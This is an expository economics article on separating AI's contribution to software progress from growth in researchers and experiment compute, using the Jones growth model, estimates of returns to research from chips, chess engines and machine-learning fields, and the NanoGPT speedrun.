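# Separating AI's contribution to software progress from growth in researchers and experiment compute

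## Why the growth rate of software does not show who produced it

AI systems get better for two broad reasons. Developers train them with more computing power, or "compute", and developers find better software, meaning training methods, model designs, data and code that get more capability from the same compute. Better software comes from research. Until recently people did nearly all of that research, testing their ideas on large banks of chips, but AI systems now do a growing part of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, showing that AI's share of approved code rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

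The share of code written by AI measures activity. It is harder to measure how much faster software improves as a result, because over the same period the leading laboratories also hired quickly and bought many more chips, and either would speed up research without AI's help. One of Anthropic's safety rules requires separating these causes. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the company's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Capabilities must be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained stretch before AI contributed much, and the plausible cause must be AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Applying such a test means subtracting the effect of growth in those inputs, and growth economics has a standard model for doing so.

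### The quantities

Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If reaching that level took 1,000 units of compute last year and takes 500 this year, A has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

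That factor over seven years is about 2.5x a year. Economists usually state such rates in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, because log points add where factors multiply. A rate of 2.5x a year is 0.94 log points, a yearly doubling is 0.69, and 1.0 log point is 2.7x. Software progress (g) is the growth rate of A in log points. Staff at frontier laboratories has grown by about 0.86 log points a year, or roughly 2.4x, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

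Training compute is the computation used in the final run that produces a model. Experiment compute (E) is the computation researchers use to test ideas before that run. The two can change independently, since a laboratory could triple its experiments while keeping its final runs the same size. Inference compute is used to run finished models, including those working as research assistants. Research done by those assistants counts here as AI's contribution, even though it requires buying chips.

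Research effort (R) combines researchers, experiment compute and any work done by AI into one number. Cunningham and colleagues use an index of this kind and acknowledge that it assumes every input interacts with the existing stock of ideas in the same way, so that the history of human research is a guide to what AI research will yield. Without some assumption like this, there is no way to apply past evidence to the present.

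### The Jones model

The model comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, and it was about whole economies. Many growth models of the time implied that an economy with more research effort should grow faster. The record of the industrialised countries did not fit. Jones changed the model so that growth in the long run depends on how fast inputs such as population *grow*, and no longer on how large they are. For AI software it reads:

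dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

On the left is the speed at which efficiency improves. (Some versions put a constant in front of the right-hand side; it only sets the units.) Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more people work at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. Below 1, the gain is smaller because people duplicate each other's work or cannot usefully split a problem between them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this with λ = 0.75 for technology in general, at which a hundredfold increase in effort speeds research up only about thirtyfold. Part of that loss comes from later recruits to a field being less able than early ones. Copies of an AI system don't get worse as their number grows, so the paper suggests a λ closer to 1 for them. A λ measured on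 people may therefore be too low for effort that comes partly from machines.

The exponent β covers ideas getting harder to find. At β = 1, a doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given amount of effort can produce; at β = 0 past success costs nothing. An idea can only be found once, as Tadepalli puts it, and AI research has already used up some easy ones, such as stripping duplicate text out of training data scraped from the web, or getting the balance right between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. Cunningham and colleagues, summarising the evidence from older industries, report that steady growth everywhere from farming to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort. (In chips, output per researcher has been falling for decades.)

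Two results follow with a little calculus. Taking logarithms of the growth-rate equation gives ln g = λ ln R − β ln A. Differentiate that with respect to time, remembering that the growth rate of A is g itself, and write g_R for the growth rate of effort:

d ln g/dt = λ·g_R − β·g

Growing effort raises the rate of progress, while progress itself lowers it by using up ideas. When the two balance, g is constant, the left side is zero, and

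g = (λ/β) · g_R

The return to research, r = λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. It also equals the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of input once both grow exponentially at steady rates (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024, *Estimating Idea Production*).

The last equation does not contain the *level* of effort. A laboratory with ten times the staff of its rival, hiring at the same proportional rate, reaches higher efficiency, but its efficiency grows at the same rate. g_R is the growth of total effort, whatever its source. New graduates, new chips and a better coding assistant all raise R, and a chart of A over time looks the same whichever of them caused the increase.

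Growth can stay steady while its causes change, as it has in the US economy. On a logarithmic scale, US living standards follow a line with a slope of 2% a year so closely that Jones (2021) calls the fit "remarkable". Yet *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* argues that US growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years, because education was improving, talent and capital were being put to better use, and a rising share of the world's effort was going into research. These sources of extra growth cannot last forever, so the trend may not continue.

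### Taking the inputs out

To separate AI from investment, split effort in two: R = u·H. Here H is the effort that comes from human researchers and their experiment compute, and u is the factor by which AI multiplies it. Growth rates add, so g_R = g_u + g_H. Putting that into the rule for change and solving for AI's part gives

g_u = (d ln g/dt + β·g)/λ − g_H

The first term is the growth in total effort that the observed progress must have required. Subtracting the growth in effort that the laboratory hired and bought leaves input-adjusted productivity, expressed as growth in effort, all of which is attributed to AI here. So far this is arithmetic from the Jones model, without any measurements, and the examples that follow use round numbers to keep the calculations simple.

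We can set λ = β = 1, so that r = 1. This choice is convenient, and the value of r matches a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, in which efficiency and effort each roughly triple every year.

Suppose software progress holds steady at 1.0 log point a year. Efficiency is then a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and someone looking for signs of AI speeding up research would find none. Now suppose H grew at only 0.6 (1.8x a year), perhaps because hiring had slowed. Holding g at 1.0 required total effort to grow at 1.0. People and experiments supplied 0.6 of that, so AI's multiplier must have grown by 0.4 log points a year, or about 1.5x. If u had stopped growing at the start, software progress in the model would have slowed to about 0.77 after one year and 0.68 after two, on its way down to 0.6. AI prevented that slowdown in this case, but a chart of A cannot show this.

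Next, suppose progress speeds up over a single year from 1.0 to 1.2 log points a year, so the chart bends upward. The change in ln g is ln 1.2, or 0.18, and the average of g over the year is about 1.10, so total effort must have grown by about 1.28 log points. If H also grew by 1.28 log points, or 3.6x, AI has added about nothing. Growth of 3.6x in a year is high but plausible, because the total stock of AI chips has been growing at about 3.3x a year, on an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and a company in the middle of a building programme could beat the average. The upward bend alone therefore does not show that AI caused the acceleration.

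The growth rate of software can overstate or understate AI's contribution, depending on how H was changing at the time.

### Where r has to come from

The subtraction needs values for λ and β, and the answer is very sensitive to them. In the earlier example, steady progress was 1.0, H grew at 0.6 and β was 1. If β is 0.5 instead, ideas get harder to find half as quickly, so the same progress requires effort to grow at only 0.5. Subtracting H's growth of 0.6 leaves −0.1 for the growth of AI's multiplier. With the same data, AI's inferred contribution has disappeared, and taken literally, the result means AI slightly slowed progress.

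When g is constant, the formula simplifies to g_u = g/r − g_H, and only the ratio r matters. Tadepalli lists published central estimates of r that include 0.83 for a computer chess program and 1.89 for language models. With the chess value, the steady laboratory's AI multiplier grows by 0.6 log points, or about 1.8x, a year. With the language-model value, it shrinks slightly. The published estimates of r are therefore consistent with either a large AI contribution or none.

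When g is changing, λ also matters separately from r. For the year in which progress rose from 1.0 to 1.2 and H grew by 1.28, setting both exponents to 0.5 leaves r at 1 but changes the inferred growth in AI's multiplier from zero to about 0.18. This is because when additional research input is less productive, the same acceleration requires more of it.

The estimate of r has to come from a period in which AI helped little. In such a period u was roughly constant and effort grew at the rate of H, so r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of H. Using the same data to estimate both r and AI's contribution assumes that all growth in effort came from H, which is the point in question, so the contribution comes out as zero whatever the numbers. For the steady laboratory, this method gives an r of 1.0/0.6, or 1.67, and an AI contribution of exactly zero. If AI was already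 helping in the baseline years and nobody counted it, r comes out too high, and every later estimate of AI's contribution comes out too low.

Clean baselines are hard to find, and even a clean one has problems:

- Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r come from years in which compute was growing very fast. Some software ideas pay off mainly in large training runs. (The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is their example.) A gain credited to research may therefore have depended on the compute, and r would be lower in a period when compute grew slowly.
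- The equation of r with the ratio of two growth rates holds exactly only when g is constant. Cunningham and colleagues think the historical record is smooth enough for this to be a fair approximation, but do not expect it to survive a real acceleration. The term d ln g/dt in the formula allows for a changing g, but it doesn't help if r itself was wrong to begin with.
- Economists have tested models of this family mostly on things that grow by a few percent a year, as Chan and colleagues also note. Frontier software improves by a factor of two or three.

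The measure of inputs matters as much as r does. Erdil and colleagues warn that counting only researchers misses growth in experiment compute, which also produces software progress. Omitting a fast-growing input from the baseline makes the estimate of r too high, while omitting it from the period under study adds its effect to u, where it looks like AI's contribution. These errors bias u in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Other factors, such as ideas from neighbouring fields or better management, also contribute to u. In addition, A is not usually observed. Researchers tend to infer it from the gain in capability that growth in training compute does not explain, so u is a residual calculated from another residual. I would trust the sign of u more than its size, and I would trust the sign only when the estimate is large.

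### Why a single gain fades

Suppose H is growing at 1.0 log point a year, λ and β are both 1, and software progress is steady at 1.0. A new coding model then permanently doubles u overnight. Under these assumptions, progress jumps to 2.0, then falls to about 1.4 after six months, 1.2 after a year and 1.07 after two. The laboratory's efficiency ends up twice as high as it would otherwise have been, but its growth rate returns to 1.0.

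The reason is β, since faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner and leaves harder ones for the same doubled effort. To hold progress at 2.0, total effort has to grow at 2.0 a year. H supplies 1.0 of that, so AI's multiplier has to supply the other 1.0 by growing 2.7x every year, on top of the original doubling. Cotra makes this argument about the laboratories, whose human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate, so the uplift from AI must keep increasing just to sustain a faster pace.

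How quickly the gain fades also depends on β. At β = 0.5, with H growing at 0.5 so that progress again starts steady at 1.0, the same doubling takes twice as long to fade, and progress is still at 1.4 after a year. A few quarters of fast progress after a good research tool is released are therefore weak evidence of a lasting change.

A multiplier could keep growing if each better model is also a better researcher. In the extreme case, full automation, effort is proportional to A. The rule for change becomes d ln g/dt = (λ − β)·g, so without any growth in people or chips, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and dies away if r is below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* works through this case but warns that the analysis leaves out experiments, which may not need much less compute as software improves. Weaker feedback is harder to see. If each log point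 of A adds half a log point to u, with λ = β = 1 and H growing at 0.5, software progress settles at 1.0. Log A then plots as a straight line, even though AI supplies half of all the growth in effort.

### People and experiments in one number

H still needs a formula to combine researchers and experiment compute into a single figure. The usual first choice is the Cobb-Douglas form, H = L^a · E^(1−a), where L is the number of researchers and a lies between 0 and 1. Growth in H is then a weighted average, a·g_L + (1−a)·g_E, and shares of spending can supply the weights. At a = 0.5, doubling either input alone raises H by a factor of 1.41. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, on the reasoning that researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, and compute is useful only when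 researchers have something worth running. If AI multiplies only the researchers' work, the uplift enters through L, so u is that uplift raised to the power a. At a = 0.5, researchers who get four times as much done only double total effort. The form also fixes the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, at 1, which means that enough extra labour can always make up for a fixed supply of experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general function that allows other values. In one variant they replace E with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which depends on experiment compute divided by training compute, so a laboratory that triples both can run no more of these experiments than before.

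## Moore's law measured per researcher

Estimating the return to research takes a long record of progress and an equally long record of effort, preferably from before AI did any of the work. Computer chips have both. The number of transistors on a processor has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a regularity that engineers call Moore's law, and the companies behind it published their research spending. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, set one record against the other, then did the same for farming, medicine, individual firms and the whole US economy. The Jones among them is the economist whose model the previous section used, and their measure is that model rearranged:

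research productivity = g / R

g is the growth rate of output and R is the effective number of researchers. If λ is 1, the ratio g/R in the Jones model equals A^(−β), which stays constant only if ideas don't get harder to find. If λ is below 1, crowding among researchers also lowers the ratio, and we can't separate the two effects from the ratio alone.

Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by a researcher's wage, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired if all of it had gone on pay. For the wage, they use the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If these men earn $100,000 on average, a company that spends $200 million on research has 2,000 effective researchers, regardless of how many it employs.

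Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) estimated research spending on chips from the accounts of more than 35 multinational companies, as they describe in the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Many of these companies also made other products, so the researchers used patents to decide how much of each research budget to include. Their broad measure counts the full research budgets of specialists such as Intel, but weights those of conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba by the share of their patents that concern semiconductors. The narrow measure applies that weighting to every company.

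From 1971 to 2014, chip density grew at a steady 0.35 log points a year, doubling every two years, while the effective number of researchers grew more than 18-fold. Research productivity, measured as the growth rate of density per effective researcher, therefore fell by the same factor. The natural logarithm of 18 is 2.89, which over 43 years comes to a decline of 0.067 log points a year. At that rate, productivity halved about every ten years, and the effective number of researchers had to grow about 7% a year to keep density growing at the same rate.

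A chart of transistor counts doesn't show the growth in research effort. If the companies had held their effort at its 1971 level, then in the Jones model with λ at 1, the doubling time would have risen from two years to nearly eight by 2014, and density would have increased roughly a thousandfold instead of more than a millionfold. Growth in the research budget accounted for most of the technology's apparent momentum. AI laboratories are raising their inputs much faster. At the growth rate that Tadepalli reported for frontier staff, an 18-fold increase takes a little over three years.

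The return to research, r, is 0.35 divided by 0.067 for chips, or about 5, which is far above the published estimates for computer chess and language models. The same method can be applied to AI, but r has to be estimated separately.

Even the 18-fold fall is a net figure. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* explains that ideas do get harder to find in this sense, but people also get better at finding them. A chip engineer in 2014 had much better design software than one in 1971. If such tools doubled what each researcher got done, true effort rose 36-fold and r is nearer 4 than 5. So chips are not a perfectly clean baseline either, since engineers were already using computers to design them.

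### Other industries and firms

Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in almost every area they studied. US crop yields grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold depending on the crop. Drug companies increased their research effort ninefold from 1970, yet the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend, and research productivity had fallen fivefold by 2014. Research productivity rose at about 12% of the 469 listed firms that the economists followed over three decades.

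As a check on the wage series, they repeated the calculations using GDP per person instead. The table shows some of those results, with r calculated as 1/β.

| Output | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −5.6% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Productivity of chip factories | 1975–2011 | −4.4% | 0.3 | 3 |
| Productivity of US farming | 1970–2007 | −2.4% | 1.5 | 0.7 |
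| US corn yield (two versions) | 1969–2009 | −8.7%, −5.0% | 6.3, 3.7 | 0.2, 0.3 |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.4% | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | −10.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

One of the two calculations for cotton is the only result in the full list with rising productivity.

Research productivity fell faster each year in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet β for chips is one-thirteenth as large. Chips improved so quickly that each doubling made further improvements only slightly harder to find. A yearly fall in output per researcher therefore has to be compared with how much the field advanced that year, because a steep fall alone doesn't show that the field is running out of ideas. Frontier AI software is improving even faster than chips did.

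### Equal steps or equal percentages

When research productivity is measured as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers, it counts as constant only if the same number of people can keep output growing by the same *percentage* indefinitely. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, asks "why should that be the benchmark?"

Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, illustrates the dispute with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research effort was roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. As yields rose, that annual gain fell from 1.5% to 1.0% of the total. Research productivity therefore declined when measured by percentage growth but stayed roughly constant when measured in bushels.

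For chips, the trend in output per researcher depends on what each idea is assumed to add. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues calculate in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, output per researcher rose about 64,000-fold over the period in which Bloom and colleagues found that it fell 18-fold.

Bloom and colleagues concede part of the point. They call their unit of ideas a convenient definition and suggest that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title, in a passage that Guzey and colleagues quote. The two chip figures are consistent, however. In the Jones model with λ at 1, the absolute gain per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β), and the percentage gain to A^(−β). Guzey and colleagues' figures imply that transistor counts rose about 1.16 million-fold. With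 β at about 0.21, the absolute gain per researcher rises 64,000-fold and the percentage gain falls 18-fold. Both figures give the same β, so subtracting inputs from progress gives the same answer with either.

Guzey and colleagues also object to the choice of units, and this objection is harder to answer. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues switched from percentage growth to years of life saved, reasoning that life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. If economists choose whichever unit makes past progress look steady, measured productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises, whatever the pace of progress. In AI, this problem applies to scores on capability tests, which have no natural unit, so changing the scale can create or remove an acceleration. Algorithmic efficiency does have a natural unit, because halving the compute needed for a given result means the same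 thing in any year.

### Patents and markets

The argument in the magazine Asterisk is that researchers find good ideas as readily as ever, but markets have become worse at turning them into growth. It rests largely on a patent study, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. The latest version (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) links US patents to census records covering private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose. Firms' patenting also became more responsive to their own research spending. A 10% increase in spending was associated with about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more by 2016.

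Patents might have become more trivial, so the economists also counted breakthrough patents, those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The number of breakthroughs per research dollar tripled, according to the summary in Asterisk. Over the same years, the average patent's stock-market value fell, and less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones.

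All of this can be true alongside an 18-fold fall, because patent counts measure absolute steps rather than percentage growth. A firm that takes out 100 patents every year produces ideas at a constant rate, but its stock of ideas grows by a smaller percentage each year. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that extra research can raise the number of patents without raising the growth rate of ideas. They also report that the growth rate of the total US patent stock increased over the period, which counts against Bloom and colleagues' argument if patents are a representative sample of ideas. It is unclear whether they are, and Fort and colleagues note that patents cover only some ideas.

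Market conditions affect some of the case studies much more than others. A better seed doesn't raise crop yields if farmers don't buy it. Figures for the whole economy reflect even more factors besides research. Guzey and colleagues point out that US productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. The economy-wide result therefore deserves less weight than the chip result. Transistor density is an engineering measurement, and weak competition between firms is a poor explanation for why each doubling came to need so many more researchers.

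The market objection is weak for AI software, because a laboratory can measure efficiency on its own models before it sells anything. A milder version still applies, because a better training method does not improve the efficiency of frontier models until someone uses it in a large run. A delay in adoption can therefore look like a fall in research productivity.

### Counting the right effort

Guzey and colleagues also dispute the 18-fold rise in research effort. Counting only the semiconductor share of each company's research, as Bloom and colleagues do in one variant, reduces the rise to eightfold. Guzey and colleagues then suppose that half of this work served other products, such as solar cells and sensors, which reduces it to fourfold. If the average researcher also produces a quarter as many ideas as before, because the most talented people went into software, the rise disappears. If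 ageing companies have also become half as effective, ideas have become easier to find.

Only the first of these steps uses data on the companies' chip research. Guzey and colleagues present the exercise as hypothetical and think it implausible that the required effort stayed constant. But the eightfold figure is a serious alternative. It implies that productivity fell by about 4.8% a year, and it raises r from 5 to about 7. An AI laboratory's headcount needs the same kind of adjustment, because not everyone it hires does research and rapid expansion may change the average ability of those who do.

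The delay between research and its results also makes productivity harder to measure. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, treat research as adding to a stock of knowledge that pays off over many years and gradually loses its value. When effort and output both grow at steady rates, a fixed delay between them drops out of r, so it has little effect on the chip estimate. But the delay matters when inputs jump. If a laboratory triples its experiments this year and the results reach its models next year, a same-year comparison shows low productivity followed by a surge, which may be wrongly attributed to AI.

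Deflating research spending by researchers' wages can hide growth in equipment and materials. Clancy illustrates this with a hypothetical industry where, after inflation, a researcher's pay rises from $20,000 in 1950 to $80,000 in 2000 and research spending rises from $20 million to $80 million. Dividing spending by pay gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money goes on pay, the industry employs 500 researchers in both years, but the other half buys each of them four times as much equipment and material in 2000.

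Clancy answers that the measure is meant to work this way. Researchers in a richer economy should have more resources to apply to a problem, and Bloom and colleagues found that even this help was not enough to keep progress going at a constant rate. Counting the extra equipment as effort would also strengthen their conclusion, because it would make the fall in productivity steeper. The conclusion does not depend on the choice of wage either. A wage series that grows one percentage point a year faster lowers the rate of decline for chips by about a point, to 5.8%. For the US as a whole, counts of full-time researchers follow the deflated spending closely.

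This defence does not work for AI. Compute is a far larger share of an AI laboratory's research costs. The fourfold increase that takes fifty years in Clancy's example takes about fourteen months at the recent growth rate of the world's stock of AI chips. Dividing the whole research bill by a wage assumes that the price of compute rises in step with pay. If compute gets cheaper instead, the calculation understates the growth in research effort. Bloom and colleagues could tolerate that error because it made their estimate more conservative, but in a study of AI's contribution it can make AI's share look too large.

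Fort and colleagues cite work that treats research labour and equipment as complements, which means a shortage of equipment can make ideas look harder to find. An AI laboratory that hires faster than it adds experiment compute could show falling output per researcher for that reason alone. Analysts therefore need separate prices and growth rates for staff and compute before combining them.

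## Software fields where research inputs can be counted

The chip estimates depended on converting company budgets into a number of researchers, but some software projects publish a direct count of research work. The best such record comes from Stockfish, a free chess program. Volunteers propose changes to its code, and a shared network of computers called Fishtest plays the changed version against the old one. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed each day from 2013 to 2024. They measured output by converting Stockfish's Elo rating, a score based on results against other players, into computing time. Doubling the program's computing time raises its rating by about 99 points, so a gain of that size counts as a doubling of efficiency.

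They also estimated r for the whole US economy and for four other software fields, where they had much less data. The methods that can work in a field depend on how much data it has.

### From a ratio to a fitted model

The naive method estimates r by dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4.

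A second method, linear regression, uses data from each short period instead of one average. Taking logarithms of the Jones model gives ln g = λ ln R − β ln A, plus a constant, so standard software can estimate λ and β by fitting a linear equation. The method requires efficiency to rise in every period, because a growth rate of zero or less has no logarithm. It therefore can't be used for the US economy, where measured productivity sometimes fell.

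More generally, we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from smooth data. If effort and efficiency both grow at exactly 1.0 log point a year, setting λ and β both to 1 fits the data perfectly, and so does setting both to 0.5, because in each case the gain from more effort exactly cancels the loss from ideas getting harder to find. To estimate λ and β separately, we need effort to jump or stall while efficiency keeps growing, so that the two effects stop moving together.

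The problem is severe in the US data, where the productivity and researcher series have a correlation of 0.974. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ reduces the useful sample for separating the exponents to a fraction 1 − ρ² of its size, so 67 years of data are equivalent to about three. Erdil and colleagues' best fit has a β of 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5, and a λ of 1.3 with a standard error of 0.8. The ratio λ/β is estimated much more precisely, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, assuming λ is above zero. The data don't firmly establish this (p = 0.13), so they are only weak evidence that the number of researchers affected US productivity at all.

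Maximum likelihood, the third method, adds randomness to the Jones model and searches for the parameters that make the observed record most probable. For Stockfish, the randomness had to include sudden jumps because efficiency rose sharply in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network for judging positions. Effort and efficiency were much less closely correlated than in the US data, so both exponents can be estimated fairly precisely. λ is 0.39 and β is 0.48, with standard errors below 0.1. The ratio λ/β is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

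An r of 0.83 is about a third of the naive estimate. The ratio of growth rates equals r only when progress has settled at the pace that growing effort can sustain. With an r of 0.83 and testing growing by 23% a year, that pace is about 19% a year, and Stockfish was improving nearly three times as fast. The fitted exponents imply that it was still using up easy gains, which the naive method wrongly attributes to the growth in testing. The gap between actual and sustainable progress closes at a rate of roughly λ times the growth of effort, which is only 9% a year for Stockfish. At an AI laboratory whose staff more than doubles every year, the same adjustment would take one to three years, depending on λ. The naive ratio should therefore be less misleading there, though it is still unreliable for a laboratory that has just changed its rate of hiring.

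For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only a single average rate of progress and used Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of values considered plausible in advance and narrows it using the data. Their starting range for r was very wide, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5. One data point narrowed it a good deal but can't show whether the Jones model fits the field.

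The input for each of these four fields is the number of people who published papers on it, taken from OpenAlex, a research database. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming is a method for finding the best plan under constraints.

| Field | Output | Input | Years | r (90% interval) | Naive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
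| Computer chess | Computing time for a given playing strength | Tests per day | 2013–2024 | 0.83 (about 0.6–1.1) | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | Training efficiency, doubling every 9 months | Authors | 2012–2022 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice needed to learn a task, halving every 11 months | Authors | 2015–2019 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | Solving speed, doubling every 2 years | Authors | 1997–2018 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 4.17 |
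| Linear programming | Solving speed, doubling every 6.3 years | Authors | 1998–2018 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 1.51 |

The interval for chess was calculated from the standard error, and the other estimates are medians. The interval for computer vision alone is wide enough that AI's contribution at the steady laboratory in the earlier example could be positive or negative.

### Why the estimates straddle 1

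Under full automation, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Growth is proportional to A^(λ−β), so with the chess exponents each doubling of efficiency takes about 6% longer than the last. With the median exponents for computer vision (λ = 1.41, β = 0.99), each doubling takes about a quarter less time. If the first took a year, the model would fit infinitely many doublings into about four years. A modest difference in r is therefore enough to change the model's result from a slowdown to an explosion, although something would stop the explosion in practice.

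Epoch AI, where the three researchers worked, gives the most weight to chess because chess has the best data, and describes the chess result as weak evidence against an explosion. Its article describes none of the results above 1 as statistically significant, although the interval for SAT solvers is entirely above 1.

The SAT result is the easiest to discount. Erdil and colleagues had no direct measurement of yearly progress in SAT solvers. They estimated it from the two-year doubling of Moore's law and a study's finding that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. The naive ratio also implies that the number of authors grew by only about 8% a year, so a small error in that count would change r a lot.

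More importantly, the chess input counts only experiments, while the other four inputs count only people. In computer vision, the naive ratio implies that the number of authors grew by about 0.64 log points a year. Suppose experiment compute grew by 1.2 log points a year over the same period and had equal weight in research effort. Total effort would then have grown by 0.92 log points a year, and the ratio would fall from 1.45 to 1.0. So I don't think the table shows that vision research is more productive than chess research.

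The estimates also measure different outputs. Epoch AI points out that the vision figure measures training efficiency and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a system needs. Full automation, however, requires AI systems that take less compute to run, so that a fixed stock of chips can do more research. Chan and colleagues consider it unknown whether research yields similar returns in training and running costs. Tadepalli's baseline figures, which mainly use running costs for output and the growth of laboratory staff for input, imply an r of about 1.07, again close to the threshold of 1.

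### A whole field and its workforce

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to cover machine learning as a whole. They built an index of the state of the art from 8,858 task-dataset pairs. The index rises when someone beats a previous best score or when researchers introduce new tests, so it can keep growing after scores on old tests reach their maximum.

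Their researcher input is the number of people employed in the United States as computer systems analysts and computer scientists, according to census data. This group is far larger than the number of AI researchers, but that does no harm if AI's share of it stays constant. The compute input is the country's stock of computing power, built up from investment and hardware prices, again with a constant share assumed for AI. They combined the two in the Cobb-Douglas form:

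Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

K is compute, L is researchers, and A is productivity in general, not algorithmic efficiency. Increasing researchers by 10% raises output by about 8%, and increasing compute by 10% raises it by about 2%.

The exponent of 0.8 on research labour comes from accounting data on another industry, not from measurements of AI research. In 2017, pay made up about 80% of the value added by American companies that sell research and development services. In a competitive market with this production function, labour's share of income equals its exponent. Compute takes a much larger share of spending at an AI laboratory, so an exponent of 0.2 for compute is probably too low there.

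With these weights, compute that doubles every two years doubles output every ten years, which is the rate at which AI papers and patents grew. The index of the state of the art grew faster, doubling every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI's share of compute rose, and they note that Nvidia's revenue went from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. They also cite an estimate that the compute used to train leading models doubled every six months from 2010 to 2022. If AI's compute grew that fast, an exponent of 0.2 would double output every two and a half years, which would remove the discrepancy with the index.

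The equation relates output to the inputs available at the time and provides one possible set of weights for adding people and compute together. It has no term for ideas getting harder to find, so it gives no value of r.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, comes closer than national employment figures to showing how much research went into a single improvement. Contestants train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, until it predicts unseen web text to a fixed standard. Everyone uses the same hardware, eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the fastest training time wins. Each record builds on the previous one's code. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that savings in computation track savings in time well, so training time is a reasonable stand-in for algorithmic efficiency.

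Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, sorted the first 77 by where their ideas came from. Most of the first 20 imported or adapted known techniques. Only one was an invention, compared with a third of the later records. That invention was Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, which developers have since used in large models such as Kimi K2. So at least some of the contestants' findings also work in bigger systems, though many small-scale tricks probably don't.

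In a later paper on the speedrun, METR (2026) estimated the cost of the human work. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 142 hours, mostly on ideas that failed, on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%. For the other records, METR had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours from the code and discussion. The model's estimates for the six records were too low, so METR multiplied all of the model's estimates by 1.58. The total came to about 1,650 hours, or about $250,000 at $150 an hour.

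This figure is rough and probably low. The correction is based on six records, and its 95% interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62. METR left out around 500 hours that one of the two contributors reported spending on thinking and chatting about ideas over the year. Those hours alone would raise the total by 30%. METR also left out contributors' chip costs, which the two put at only $3,000 to $4,000 each.

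A 1% speed-up cost about $200 for the early records and about $2,500 from about record 19 onwards. The early contestants were mostly borrowing techniques that other people had already paid to develop, so the increase overstates how much harder it became to find ideas. Once the borrowing slowed, the cost changed surprisingly little while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. If a 1% gain costs the same after efficiency has doubled, β is close to zero and r = λ/β is very large. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

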